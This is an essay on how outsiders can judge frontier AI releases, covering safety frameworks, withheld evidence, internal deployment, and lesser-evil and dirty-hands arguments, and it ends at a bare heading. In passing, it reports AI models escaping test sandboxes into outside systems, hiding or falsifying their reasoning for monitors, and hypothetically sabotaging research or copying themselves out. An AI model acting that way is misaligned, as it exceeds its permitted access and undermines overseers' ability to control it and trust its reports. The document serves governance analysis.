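# Judging risky AI releases from outside: transparency duties, confidential evidence and the lesser-evil defence

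## What is decided when a risky AI model is released, and what stays confidential?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. For each new model, a developer decides whether to keep it in the laboratory, let its own staff use it, give a few customers access or open it to everyone. All but the first count as deployment. The developers admit that the choice can be dangerous. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), an article for the news site The Next Web. Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its makers did not intend. Anthropic removed some passages before it published the rating, and much of the evidence behind such ratings never leaves the company.

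Most developers have published rules for the decision, usually called safety frameworks, which set out which capabilities call for which safeguards and who decides. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counts twelve companies with a framework by December 2025. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting a deployment, and eight for halting development. The frameworks began as promises, and Anthropic still describes its own as voluntary, although California law now requires large developers to publish one. Developers also revise them, and Anthropic brought three new versions of its framework into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026.

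### From training run to launch

The decision about releasing a risky model starts before the model is finished. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns tasks by trial and error and is rewarded for success, and a capable enough model can do damage during this training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, therefore begins with the research stage, when the company confines models to sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. Internal and external deployment come later.

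Next, staff test what the model can do. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company runs a set of repeatable tests before deployment, using tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability itself. A low score can help rule the ability out, but a high score does not prove that the model has it, so OpenAI adds slower evidence, such as attempts by human experts to get harmful help from the model. It also treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since people may later find better ways to draw them out.

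Staff then compare the results with the framework's thresholds. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's second tier if it gives meaningful help to novices, people with only a basic technical background, in creating a known threat. It reaches the third if an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if the model, connected to laboratory equipment, could carry out the whole process without a human. Deciding whether a model meets a threshold takes judgment. OpenAI calls its judgment "holistic", and it has sometimes treated a model as meeting a threshold because it could not show that the model fell below it. In August 2026 the company had only "preliminary evidence" that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

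OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which is older than the company's governance framework and partly overlaps with it, sets safeguards according to the threshold a model reaches. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. These safeguards typically include filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring of users, and tight control over the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels, but the governance framework gives no figure for the acceptable level, so outsiders cannot apply the rule themselves.

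At OpenAI, a panel of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The company also records why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes would invalidate that reasoning. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it publicly acknowledges the change and keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

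After sign-off, the model may go to staff, then to selected customers or contractors, then to the public. The release may stop at any of these stages.

### The documents and the outside reviewers

A system card accompanies a model at launch and describes the tests the developer ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it chose. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that use of such documents is uneven across the industry. A risk report comes out on a schedule and covers a developer's models together, including unreleased ones. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

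A safety case is more ambitious. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) said the company wanted structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, but described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

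Third-party evaluators, such as METR, are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names three others: Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Evaluators' access to evidence varies a good deal. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), two weeks later, METR had a private version and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

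### Internal use is also a risky deployment

Testing before public launch suits products whose main danger falls on the buyer, such as cars and toys. AI models can harm people who never bought anything, and METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, describes three ways this could happen without any launch. Someone may steal the weights, an employee may misuse the model, or the model may pursue aims nobody gave it while working as an agent on long tasks with little supervision, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company. A developer can end the risks of public access by withdrawing the model, but someone could still steal the weights for as long as the company holds them.

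*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it, and gives reasons to think it could be worse than public use. A model used inside the company may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions. The company will also want to use it for AI research, its most valuable work, so a model with hidden aims might help build its successors. When they wrote, Stix and colleagues had no public evidence on how carefully companies checked such use.

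AI models have breached outside systems during testing, without customers playing any part. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models under test had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that customers' use is less likely than the company's own use to lead to catastrophe, at least through misalignment that is already known or that appears only in particular contexts.

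That report also revealed a model the public could not otherwise have known about. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not plan to release "Model 2", which appears to be more powerful than Mythos, its top model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) highlights that Model 2 scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of how far a model can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Developers publish a system card when they launch a model, so a model that never launches may never get one. OpenAI's governance framework covers internal use only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight.

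Problems with limited access can go unnoticed by outsiders, and for a while by the company itself. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated and conversed with its models. Constantin reported that about 50,000 people had this access and produced some 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the blocking also disabled the logging, so Anthropic had to search the transcripts afterwards. It used a model to do this, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, which is deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. That suggests there was little abuse.

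### What developers withhold, and for whose benefit

Outsiders usually lack six kinds of evidence.

- Full test results. To review Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR could draw on five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, as it records in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.
- Raw model reasoning, the step-by-step text that many models write before they answer or act. In a follow-up letter about the July incidents, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress complained that Anthropic had not fully answered questions about the models' instructions and what their reasoning showed.
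- Safeguard details, such as what a filter misses and on which traffic it runs.
- Internal dissent. The same letter repeated an unanswered question about whether anyone, inside the company or outside, had warned it of such an incident.
- Incident logs. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. The letter asked which period, models and types of test those runs covered.
- The alternatives considered, such as a delay or a narrower launch. OpenAI promises to document why it accepts a risk. Its governance framework contains no matching promise to record the options it turned down.

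These gaps limit what even a patient reader can judge. Mowshowitz read all 186 pages of Anthropic's August report and found many of its points about hidden misalignment "hard to evaluate as an outsider". Those points rest on experience with Anthropic's training methods that only its staff have.

Four reasons for secrecy come up, and they do not all serve the same people. The one that best serves the public is that some information would help attackers. A list of questions that get past a weapons filter, for example, is useful mainly to someone trying to get past it. Anthropic gave the risk of misuse as one of two reasons for cutting text from its pilot risk report in 2025. The second reason for secrecy is security. In October 2026 Anthropic described how its models had, among other things, exploited a software flaw and worked around access restrictions. It did not name the affected organisations,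 because they had asked it not to and because naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. METR, which wants more openness, accepts that transparency sometimes trades off against security. Both reasons protect the public, but they can also spare a company some embarrassment.

The other ground for redaction in the pilot report was protecting trade secrets. Anthropic cut commercially sensitive text where it saw no "commensurate public benefit" in publishing it. This mainly serves the company. Withholding training methods may also benefit the public, because publishing them would help careless rivals catch up, but this argument hardly applies to test failures or incident logs. Secrecy to limit legal exposure serves the company most clearly, since an employee's written warning can become evidence in a lawsuit. The best public-interest argument for it is that people may write more frankly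 when they don't expect a court to read their words.

The developer usually weighs these reasons itself, though for the pilot report Anthropic showed METR the removed text and asked whether the cuts were appropriate. Reasons for confidentiality can also expire. Disclosing that the contractors' filters were off would have invited abuse while the gap was open, but Anthropic closed it in April 2026 and did not disclose it until August. Anthropic may have spent some of those months searching the transcripts, but the case for silence was much weaker once the gap was closed.

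### What employees know that outsiders do not

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models to Axios that were hard or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought the problem could be fixed. Employees with direct knowledge of what a release would mean feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

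An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither spokesperson disputes that the models are hard to control.

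This evidence is hard to weigh. The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people may not be representative of two large companies. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. But the sources may have seen the test results, which almost none of the article's readers had. The official account available to readers was older. Anthropic's August report, which gave a rating of "low", described the company's models as of 15 July.

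Suppose one of these companies releases such a model anyway. Outsiders can at least ask whether it complied with its safety framework. But a company can follow all its own rules and still lack good enough reasons for releasing the model. What would an outsider need to know to call the release justified?

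## When would a risky release count as the lesser evil?

A developer that releases a model it calls dangerous can argue that holding it back would have been worse. Philosophers call this a lesser-evil justification, meaning that someone may do a harmful or risky thing because it prevents clearly greater harm. In their usual example, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Most philosophers think the bystander may divert it.

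A developer that defends a release in this way has to establish five premises.

1. Holding back would itself allow serious harm.
2. Releasing the model prevents or reduces that harm.
3. The harm prevented clearly outweighs the harm risked.
4. No safer option, such as a delay, limited access or stronger safeguards, would do nearly as well.
5. No moral constraint on exposing people to risk without their consent forbids the release.

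The bystander in the trolley problem can see the trolley, the switch and both tracks, but a developer has to estimate the equivalent facts, and outsiders have to judge those estimates.

### Is holding back dangerous?

When a developer holds a model back, it loses revenue and the public loses whatever good the model would have done. The lost revenue is not a serious harm to the public, although it might have paid for safety research. Lost medical progress could be a serious harm, and if a model's risks are small, such benefits may be reason enough to release it.

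They carry less weight where the possible harm is extreme. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left a grant-maker to work on the character of Anthropic's Claude models, discusses such a case in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Carlsmith does not believe that medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk of developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Carlsmith thinks the only viable justifications appeal to the possibility that someone else will develop it anyway. So for the most dangerous models, premise 1 is mainly a claim about what rivals will do.

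Claims that a rival is close have been wrong before. William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, compares the AI race with the Manhattan Project. Many scientists joined that project to keep Hitler from getting the atomic bomb first, but Germany turned out not to be close to building one. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take the possibility of a bomb seriously, later said he would have done nothing if he had known this. Saunders warns developers not to "race your own shadow" and wants them to track how close their rivals are.

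A developer can reply that it may be too late to act by the time it has proof. Saunders agrees that public test scores show a fairly close race among Western companies. But a rival with an equally capable model is a reason to release only if the rival would handle its model worse. Saunders thinks some companies would be more responsible than others, but is unsure how much difference this makes.

### The replacement argument

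Even if a rival's release would be dangerous, the developer still has to show that its own release helps. The usual case for premise 2 is the replacement argument that holding back is pointless or worse because a less careful rival would release anyway. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of reasoning in a 1975 paper, *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*. He observed that most of us are reluctant to take "if I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously, yet anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences will find it hard to refute.

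Some made-up numbers show what the argument requires. Suppose the developer's own release carries a 2% risk of catastrophe and a rival's carries 5%. If the developer holds back, there is an 80% chance that the rival releases. Holding back therefore carries a 4% risk (80% of 5%).

If the developer releases, the total depends on displacement, which is how far its release lowers the chance that the more dangerous rival release happens. Call the rival's remaining chance of releasing *q*, and assume that the two risks are independent and the catastrophes equally bad. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then:

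1 − (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.05*q*)

| Developer's choice | Rival's chance of releasing | Total risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 80% | 4.0% |
| Release, with full displacement | 0% | 2.0% |
| Release, at the break-even point | about 41% | 4.0% |
| Release, with no displacement | 80% | about 5.9% |

Releasing is the safer choice only if it cuts the chance that the rival releases its model from 80% to below about 41%. A model that is less than half as risky as the rival's can still make the world more dangerous, because the rival's model may come out as well. The break-even point is also sensitive to the developer's estimate of its own risk. If that risk is 3% instead of 2%, the release has to push the rival's chance below about 21%. At 4%, releasing brings no gain even if it is certain to stop the rival.

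Displacement depends on how the rival's managers, investors and customers respond, so the developer's test results cannot supply a figure for it. Those tests help estimate the 2%, though not very precisely, since developers tend to publish ratings such as "low" instead of percentages. Evidence of the rival's response would have to come from its plans, or from what rivals did after earlier launches. The argument is even harder to make for purely internal use, because a rival is unlikely to change its plans in response to a model it doesn't know about.

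A release can also make the rival's release more likely, because other developers can use a public model for their own research or train their models on its outputs. If the rival's chance of releasing rises to 90%, the total risk is about 6.4%. Holding back may encourage others to hold back too. Glover thought that "acts of moral independence" weaken social pressure on other people. If one developer's restraint made it easier for the rival to wait, and cut the rival's chance of releasing to 60%, the total risk from holding back would be only 3%. A release would then be safer only if it brought the rival's chance below about 20%.

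The rival can use the same argument. Each company may sincerely believe it is the careful one, and if both release, the total risk in the example is about 6.9%. Teaching notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) describe a worry, taken from Glover's paper, that people would use specious "no difference" arguments to rationalise terrible behaviour. This worry is a good reason to ask a developer for its numbers, though it does not refute a developer whose numbers are right.

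### How developers write rivals into their plans

Anthropic has long bet that the world is safer with a safety-focused company at the frontier. Its chief executive restates this bet in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026). He hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which other companies adopt Anthropic's published safety methods and match its practices to attract staff. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

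In the worked example, Anthropic is mostly betting that the rival's 5% risk will fall, whatever happens to its 80% chance of releasing. If that chance stays at 80%, the rival's risk has to fall below about 2.6% before the developer's own release breaks even. Amodei's evidence is that recruits tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that those companies then take an interest. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how much safer the rivals have become.

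It also supports having such a company more than it supports any one release. Anthropic can publish a safety method without launching a dangerous model, and Amodei says the effect also works, though less powerfully, for companies that are not in the lead. He concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", which counts against the bet.

Concern about rivals led Anthropic to rewrite its safety framework in February 2026. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that in the first version of the policy Anthropic had promised to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready in time.

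Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Version 3.4 (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

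The policy now commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are, roughly, models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon. It will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
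- Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained. It will delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good, as far as it can tell.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances.

These conditions treat uncertainty differently than a lesser-evil defence does. If Anthropic cannot tell what its competitors are doing, neither commitment applies and the policy does not oblige it to delay. A developer that uses the lesser-evil defence has to show that its release would reduce the danger from a rival, so not knowing what rivals are doing counts against release. Many outsiders object to the revision for a simpler reason. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its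 commitments.

The policy also has rules for what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, which means arguing that its own systems add relatively little to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on this argument, it must publish what it knows about competitors' abilities and safeguards, how the comparison affected its assessment, the benefits of going ahead, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

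These disclosures are useful, but they do not include an estimate of displacement, and the word "unavoidably" suggests that no displacement occurs. If the rival's risk stays the same whatever the developer does, releasing in the worked example raises the total risk from 4% to 5.9%. A marginal risk analysis can show that the developer adds little risk, but to show that the release is the lesser evil, the developer must also show that it prevents some harm.

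Small additions to risk can also add up. Glover imagined a hundred bandits who each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls. No single theft is noticeable, but the villagers are left with no lunch. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the total harm, even if nobody can perceive that share. Similarly, five developers that each add an independent 2% risk create a total risk of about 9.6%.

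OpenAI's clause on rivals lets the company adjust its requirements only after a less careful developer has released a high-risk system, when it is too late to prevent that release. If the rival's model carries a 5% risk, releasing a second model with a 2% risk raises the total to about 6.9%, unless customers leave the riskier model for the safer one. Being more careful than the rival, as the clause requires, is therefore not enough to make a release the lesser evil.

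### How much better must releasing be?

Premise 3 requires the benefits to clearly outweigh the costs. Saunders wants "overwhelming evidence of net benefit" before anyone imposes significant risks on others. Benefits worth 1.1 times the costs would not be enough, but benefits worth ten times the costs might be, if the people estimating them were confident that they had not made a tenfold error. Saunders also wants them to examine the benefits as rigorously as the costs, and independent people to review the case.

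The worked example falls well short of this standard. Even with full displacement, the developer removes a 4% risk and adds a 2% one, so it prevents only twice the harm it risks. To reach ten times, its own risk would have to be 0.4% or less, unless the model brought other large benefits. Saunders would tolerate even less absolute risk. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations ruled this out. Saunders thinks even a one-in-a-thousand remaining chance would probably have been too high.

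One objection is that such a large margin favours doing nothing, which also harms people. If holding back really carries a 4% risk and releasing carries 2%, a developer that waits for a tenfold advantage accepts twice the risk for the sake of caution. Saunders answers that developers' estimates are unreliable, and that when a failure cannot be undone, people should fear the harm from acting more than the harm from not acting. The second reason is weaker if the rival's release could be just as irreversible, and the argument for a wide margin then has to rest on error and bias. A company that stands to earn billions from a launch has a motive to find that the launch is safe. The published case for the benefits can also be thin. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does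 their job.

If the margin is wide enough, the developer might be required to release the model, rather than just permitted to. In her 2018 paper *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming*, the philosopher Helen Frowe argues that people are ordinarily required to act on a lesser-evil justification. She holds that we normally have a duty to rescue others, even if the rescue harms innocent people, unless it demands too much of us or violates someone's rights. The bystander therefore has to divert the trolley. On this view, a developer that could establish all five premises would usually do wrong by withholding the model.

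*Must we turn the trolley?* (Lillehammer, 2023) defends the more common view that the bystander may divert the trolley but need not. One argument is that the reasons for saving people and the reasons against infringing someone's right not to be killed can be roughly balanced. Saving one more life may then not settle whether to divert the trolley, just as a slightly higher salary does not settle a choice between careers as different as law and philosophy. The bystander would have to act if enough lives were at stake, but either choice is permissible across a wide range of smaller numbers.

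If that is right, a developer whose case falls within the range may release its model but cannot claim that it had no choice. Its critics also cannot settle the matter by slightly changing an estimate.

### Was a safer option available?

A release can be better than doing nothing and still be unjustified if the developer could have done something safer. In November 2026 Anthropic combined several safer options. It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve future ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according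 to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*.

Forecasters doubt that these steps would delay AI progress for long enough. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model of AI progress and found that a 14-day wait like Anthropic's would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Research would continue during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the one held back.

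This figure measures how much later superintelligence arrives, but a delay can also make the developer's own model safer. Suppose that six weeks of security work cuts the risk of a release from 2% to 1%, and that the rival is no more likely to release in the meantime. Then delay is the better option even if it barely slows the industry. Premise 4 therefore depends on how much risk the work removes and what the rival does while it goes on. Delay also doesn't always hurt a developer commercially. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, although one morning's trading is little evidence of what a long pause would cost.

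Delaying only the public launch can also do harm. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post on the blog AI Futures Notes, argues that the decisive danger may come earlier, when a model with hidden aims helps to build its successor inside the company, and that it may be too late to intervene by the time anyone considers a public launch. Meanwhile, the gap between the company's private models and everyone else's grows. The public and outside researchers understand less of what is coming, and power becomes concentrated among fewer people. According to the post, giving a few partners access probably misses most of the benefits of a public launch.

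The post tentatively advises companies to delay public release only if they also slow development and internal use. It concedes that delay probably reduces the near-term risk of misuse once models are dangerous enough. It also concedes that public release can speed up rivals' research, which it considers perhaps the biggest drawback. So the argument works best for models whose main danger is misalignment and worst for those that could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's November measures partly follow the advice, since they restrict training and internal research as well as release. But the internal restrictions last only 14 days, while the release pause has no fixed end.

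Other critics think the options should include stopping. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the race to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little is no substitute for stopping the car. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Lifland replies that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development, as slowly as it could without losing.

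No developer can by itself bring about an agreement to slow down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that describes intense pressure on each company not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown. A developer that pleads the lesser evil should at least show that it sought such an agreement, because otherwise it is helping to sustain the competition it gives as its excuse.

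### May a company take this bet with other people's lives?

A release might pass the first four tests and still wrong the people it puts at risk. Many philosophers think there are limits on harming people even to prevent greater harm. For example, a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with the organs. Kamm (2024), in the Tanner Lectures, asks why this is wrong when a bystander may divert a trolley from five people towards one. Kamm also asks whether someone may redirect a flood or an unmanned missile from a large city towards a country town with few people in it, even if killing in some other way to save the city would be wrong.

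A risky release resembles the trolley case in that the developer does not use anyone's death as a means, and any catastrophe would be a side effect. But the bystander in the trolley case redirects an existing threat, while the developer creates a new one. A defender of the release can answer that the same people are in danger either way. If the release fully displaces the rival, everyone's risk falls from 4% to 2%, so nobody is in the position of the person on the side track, who dies for the sake of the others. This is a good answer if displacement is high, but if it is low, the developer has added to a danger that nobody agreed to face.

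Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, since airlines may fly over people who never agreed to the small risk of a crash. But public authorities set the safety rules for flying, and even the worst crash does not threaten humanity. Saunders therefore asks for "as broad and legitimate authority" as circumstances allow, and at the very least wants people without a conflict of interest to take part in the decision. A chief executive's approval falls well short of that. Saunders recalls that a senior OpenAI executive, discussing an early draft of the company's framework, asked whether one might ever want to deploy a system in the most dangerous category. Saunders and several others argued for a commitment not to do so, and OpenAI made one.

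Carlsmith joined Anthropic despite agreeing with much of the critics' case. Carlsmith puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk". Carlsmith's defence is that frontier companies can do unusual good, for instance by studying dangerous behaviour in the newest models, sharing the evidence and supporting regulation, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do it. Carlsmith feels worse about an AI industry without Anthropic, but warns that the comparison may mislead, since Anthropic's staff would then be doing something else. Some competitors also seem determined to go ahead whatever Anthropic or anyone else does.

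One reader replied under the post that it read like a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic. Another thought Carlsmith had simply weighed the considerations differently. The disagreement is partly about whether joining a dangerous enterprise to improve it is the same as approving of what it does. Carlsmith thinks it is not, and also thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own. So even if the defence succeeds, it justifies only a person's choice of job. For a release, the company would still have to answer the question of consent, and perhaps owe something to the people it exposed to risk.

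Each premise therefore calls for different evidence, and much of it lies outside the developer's own tests.

| Premise | Facts needed to judge it | Who is likely to have them |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Holding back allows serious harm | What rivals are about to release, how dangerous it would be, and which benefits the public would lose | Rivals and governments; the developer has estimates |
| 2. Releasing reduces that harm | How the release would change rivals' plans and safeguards, and how they reacted to earlier releases | Rivals; launch dates give outsiders partial evidence |
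| 3. The harm prevented clearly outweighs the harm risked | The risk left after safeguards, the size of the benefits, and the uncertainty in both | The developer, and evaluators with access to its evidence |
| 4. No safer option would do nearly as well | Which options the developer considered, how much risk each would have removed, and why it rejected them | The developer |
| 5. No constraint forbids the release | Who bears the risk, whether their own danger rises or falls, and who with public authority approved it | The developer and regulators; the rest is moral judgment |

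## If a release was the lesser evil, does the developer still owe anything?

Suppose a developer has established all five premises of the lesser-evil defence, so that releasing its dangerous model was better than holding it back. Some philosophers think it might still have something to apologise for, though the defence implies otherwise. In their view, a person can make the right decision and still wrong somebody by it, and must then answer for the wrong. They call this the problem of dirty hands, after a play by Jean-Paul Sartre in which a Communist leader asks whether anyone can govern innocently.

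### Right overall and still wrong

In *Political Action* (1973), the American political theorist Michael Walzer thought that nobody could govern innocently, and he used two invented cases to explain why. In one, a decent candidate can win an important election only by making a deal with a dishonest ward boss, a local politician who controls votes. The boss wants a say in school construction contracts for the next four years. The candidate is reluctant even to consider the deal. Some supporters back him because they believe he does not make such deals, and he may wonder whether he is tempted for the sake of the cause or of his own career. Walzer thinks the candidate should make the deal if enough depends on the election, and that his supporters should want the person who makes it to have these scruples.

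In the other case, a politician wins office by promising to end a colonial war that he has always opposed. He goes to the colonial capital to negotiate and arrives during a terrorist campaign. The authorities hold a rebel leader who probably knows where the rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings. The bombs will go off within 24 hours. The politician believes that torture is always wrong, and often said so in his campaign, but he orders the man tortured to save the people in the buildings.

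Walzer concludes that the politician did what he had to do and also "committed a moral crime", so sadness is not enough. St Augustine described a soldier who grieves over killing in a just war, but he did not think the soldier had done anything wrong. Walzer thinks the politician has done wrong and can show that he is still a good man only by admitting his guilt and bearing it.

This is a different plea from a lesser-evil justification, and also from an excuse.

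| Plea | Was it the right decision? | Did it wrong anyone? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesser-evil justification | Yes | No | No guilt |
| Excuse | No | Yes | Less blame, or none |
| Dirty hands | Yes | Yes | Guilt, and a duty to answer for the wrong |

A developer may have an excuse if its tests missed a danger that nobody could have foreseen. If it knew of the danger and released the model to prevent a worse one, it needs a justification instead. If it pleads dirty hands, it claims that it was right to release the model but still wronged the people it put at risk.

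The difference matters most for the fifth premise, that no moral constraint forbids the release. A constraint may fail to forbid a release because it does not apply, or because stronger reasons override it. Walzer holds that a rule still stands when someone has good reason to override it. If there is a rule against exposing people to serious danger without their consent, the developer has broken it, even if releasing the system was right.

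Bernard Williams argues in *Politics and Moral Character* that if someone breaks a routine promise to save a drowning child, the person let down has no complaint once they hear the reason. But when a politician lies to people or uses them for a good end, they may understand why and still have a right to complain. Williams calls what is left a "moral remainder". It is especially likely when the reason for acting is a good outcome and the thing sacrificed is somebody's right. He adds that the possible gains in politics can seem so large that even a small chance of achieving them appears to justify acting. The victims may then find that a politician has violated their rights "for the sake of an outside chance".

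A frontier developer reasons in much the same way. In the earlier worked example, holding back carried a 4% risk of catastrophe, so there was a 96% chance that the disaster the developer hoped to prevent would never have happened. The release may still be the right choice, but it exposes people to the new model's 2% risk for a benefit they probably would not have needed. Williams accepts that people who enter politics must expect some rough treatment. The same could apply to a developer's staff and investors, but it does not apply to everyone else who bears the risk.

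### Only in an emergency?

Walzer later became much stricter about when dirty hands are justified, as C.A.J. Coady recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*. In a 1977 book on the ethics of war, Walzer argued that a "supreme emergency" justified the Allied bombing of German cities early in the Second World War, although it deliberately killed civilians. He believed a Nazi victory was then likely enough, and would have been terrible enough, to warrant the bombing. He thought the later raids were simply immoral. By 2004 he held that only a threat to a community's survival could justify dirty hands. That standard would rule out the deal with the ward boss, and probably the torture too.

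An AI catastrophe could easily be grave enough to meet this standard. It is harder to show that the emergency is real and that the release is a last resort. Walzer doubted terrorists who said that violence was their last resort, because it was often "just last for the sake of the excuse". A developer's claim that release was a last resort is open to the same doubt if the developer never seriously considered a delay.

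A lesser-evil justification also lasts only as long as the emergency. Coady (2018), in *Notes to The Problem of Dirty Hands*, points out that Walzer's argument may justify very little of the bombing of German cities, since the threat of a German invasion ended with the Battle of Britain in 1940. Likewise, if a developer releases a dangerous model to counter a rival's project and that project fails, the developer loses its reason for keeping the model available. It would have to keep checking whether the threat remains, and be ready to withdraw the model.

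### Is a justified wrong a contradiction?

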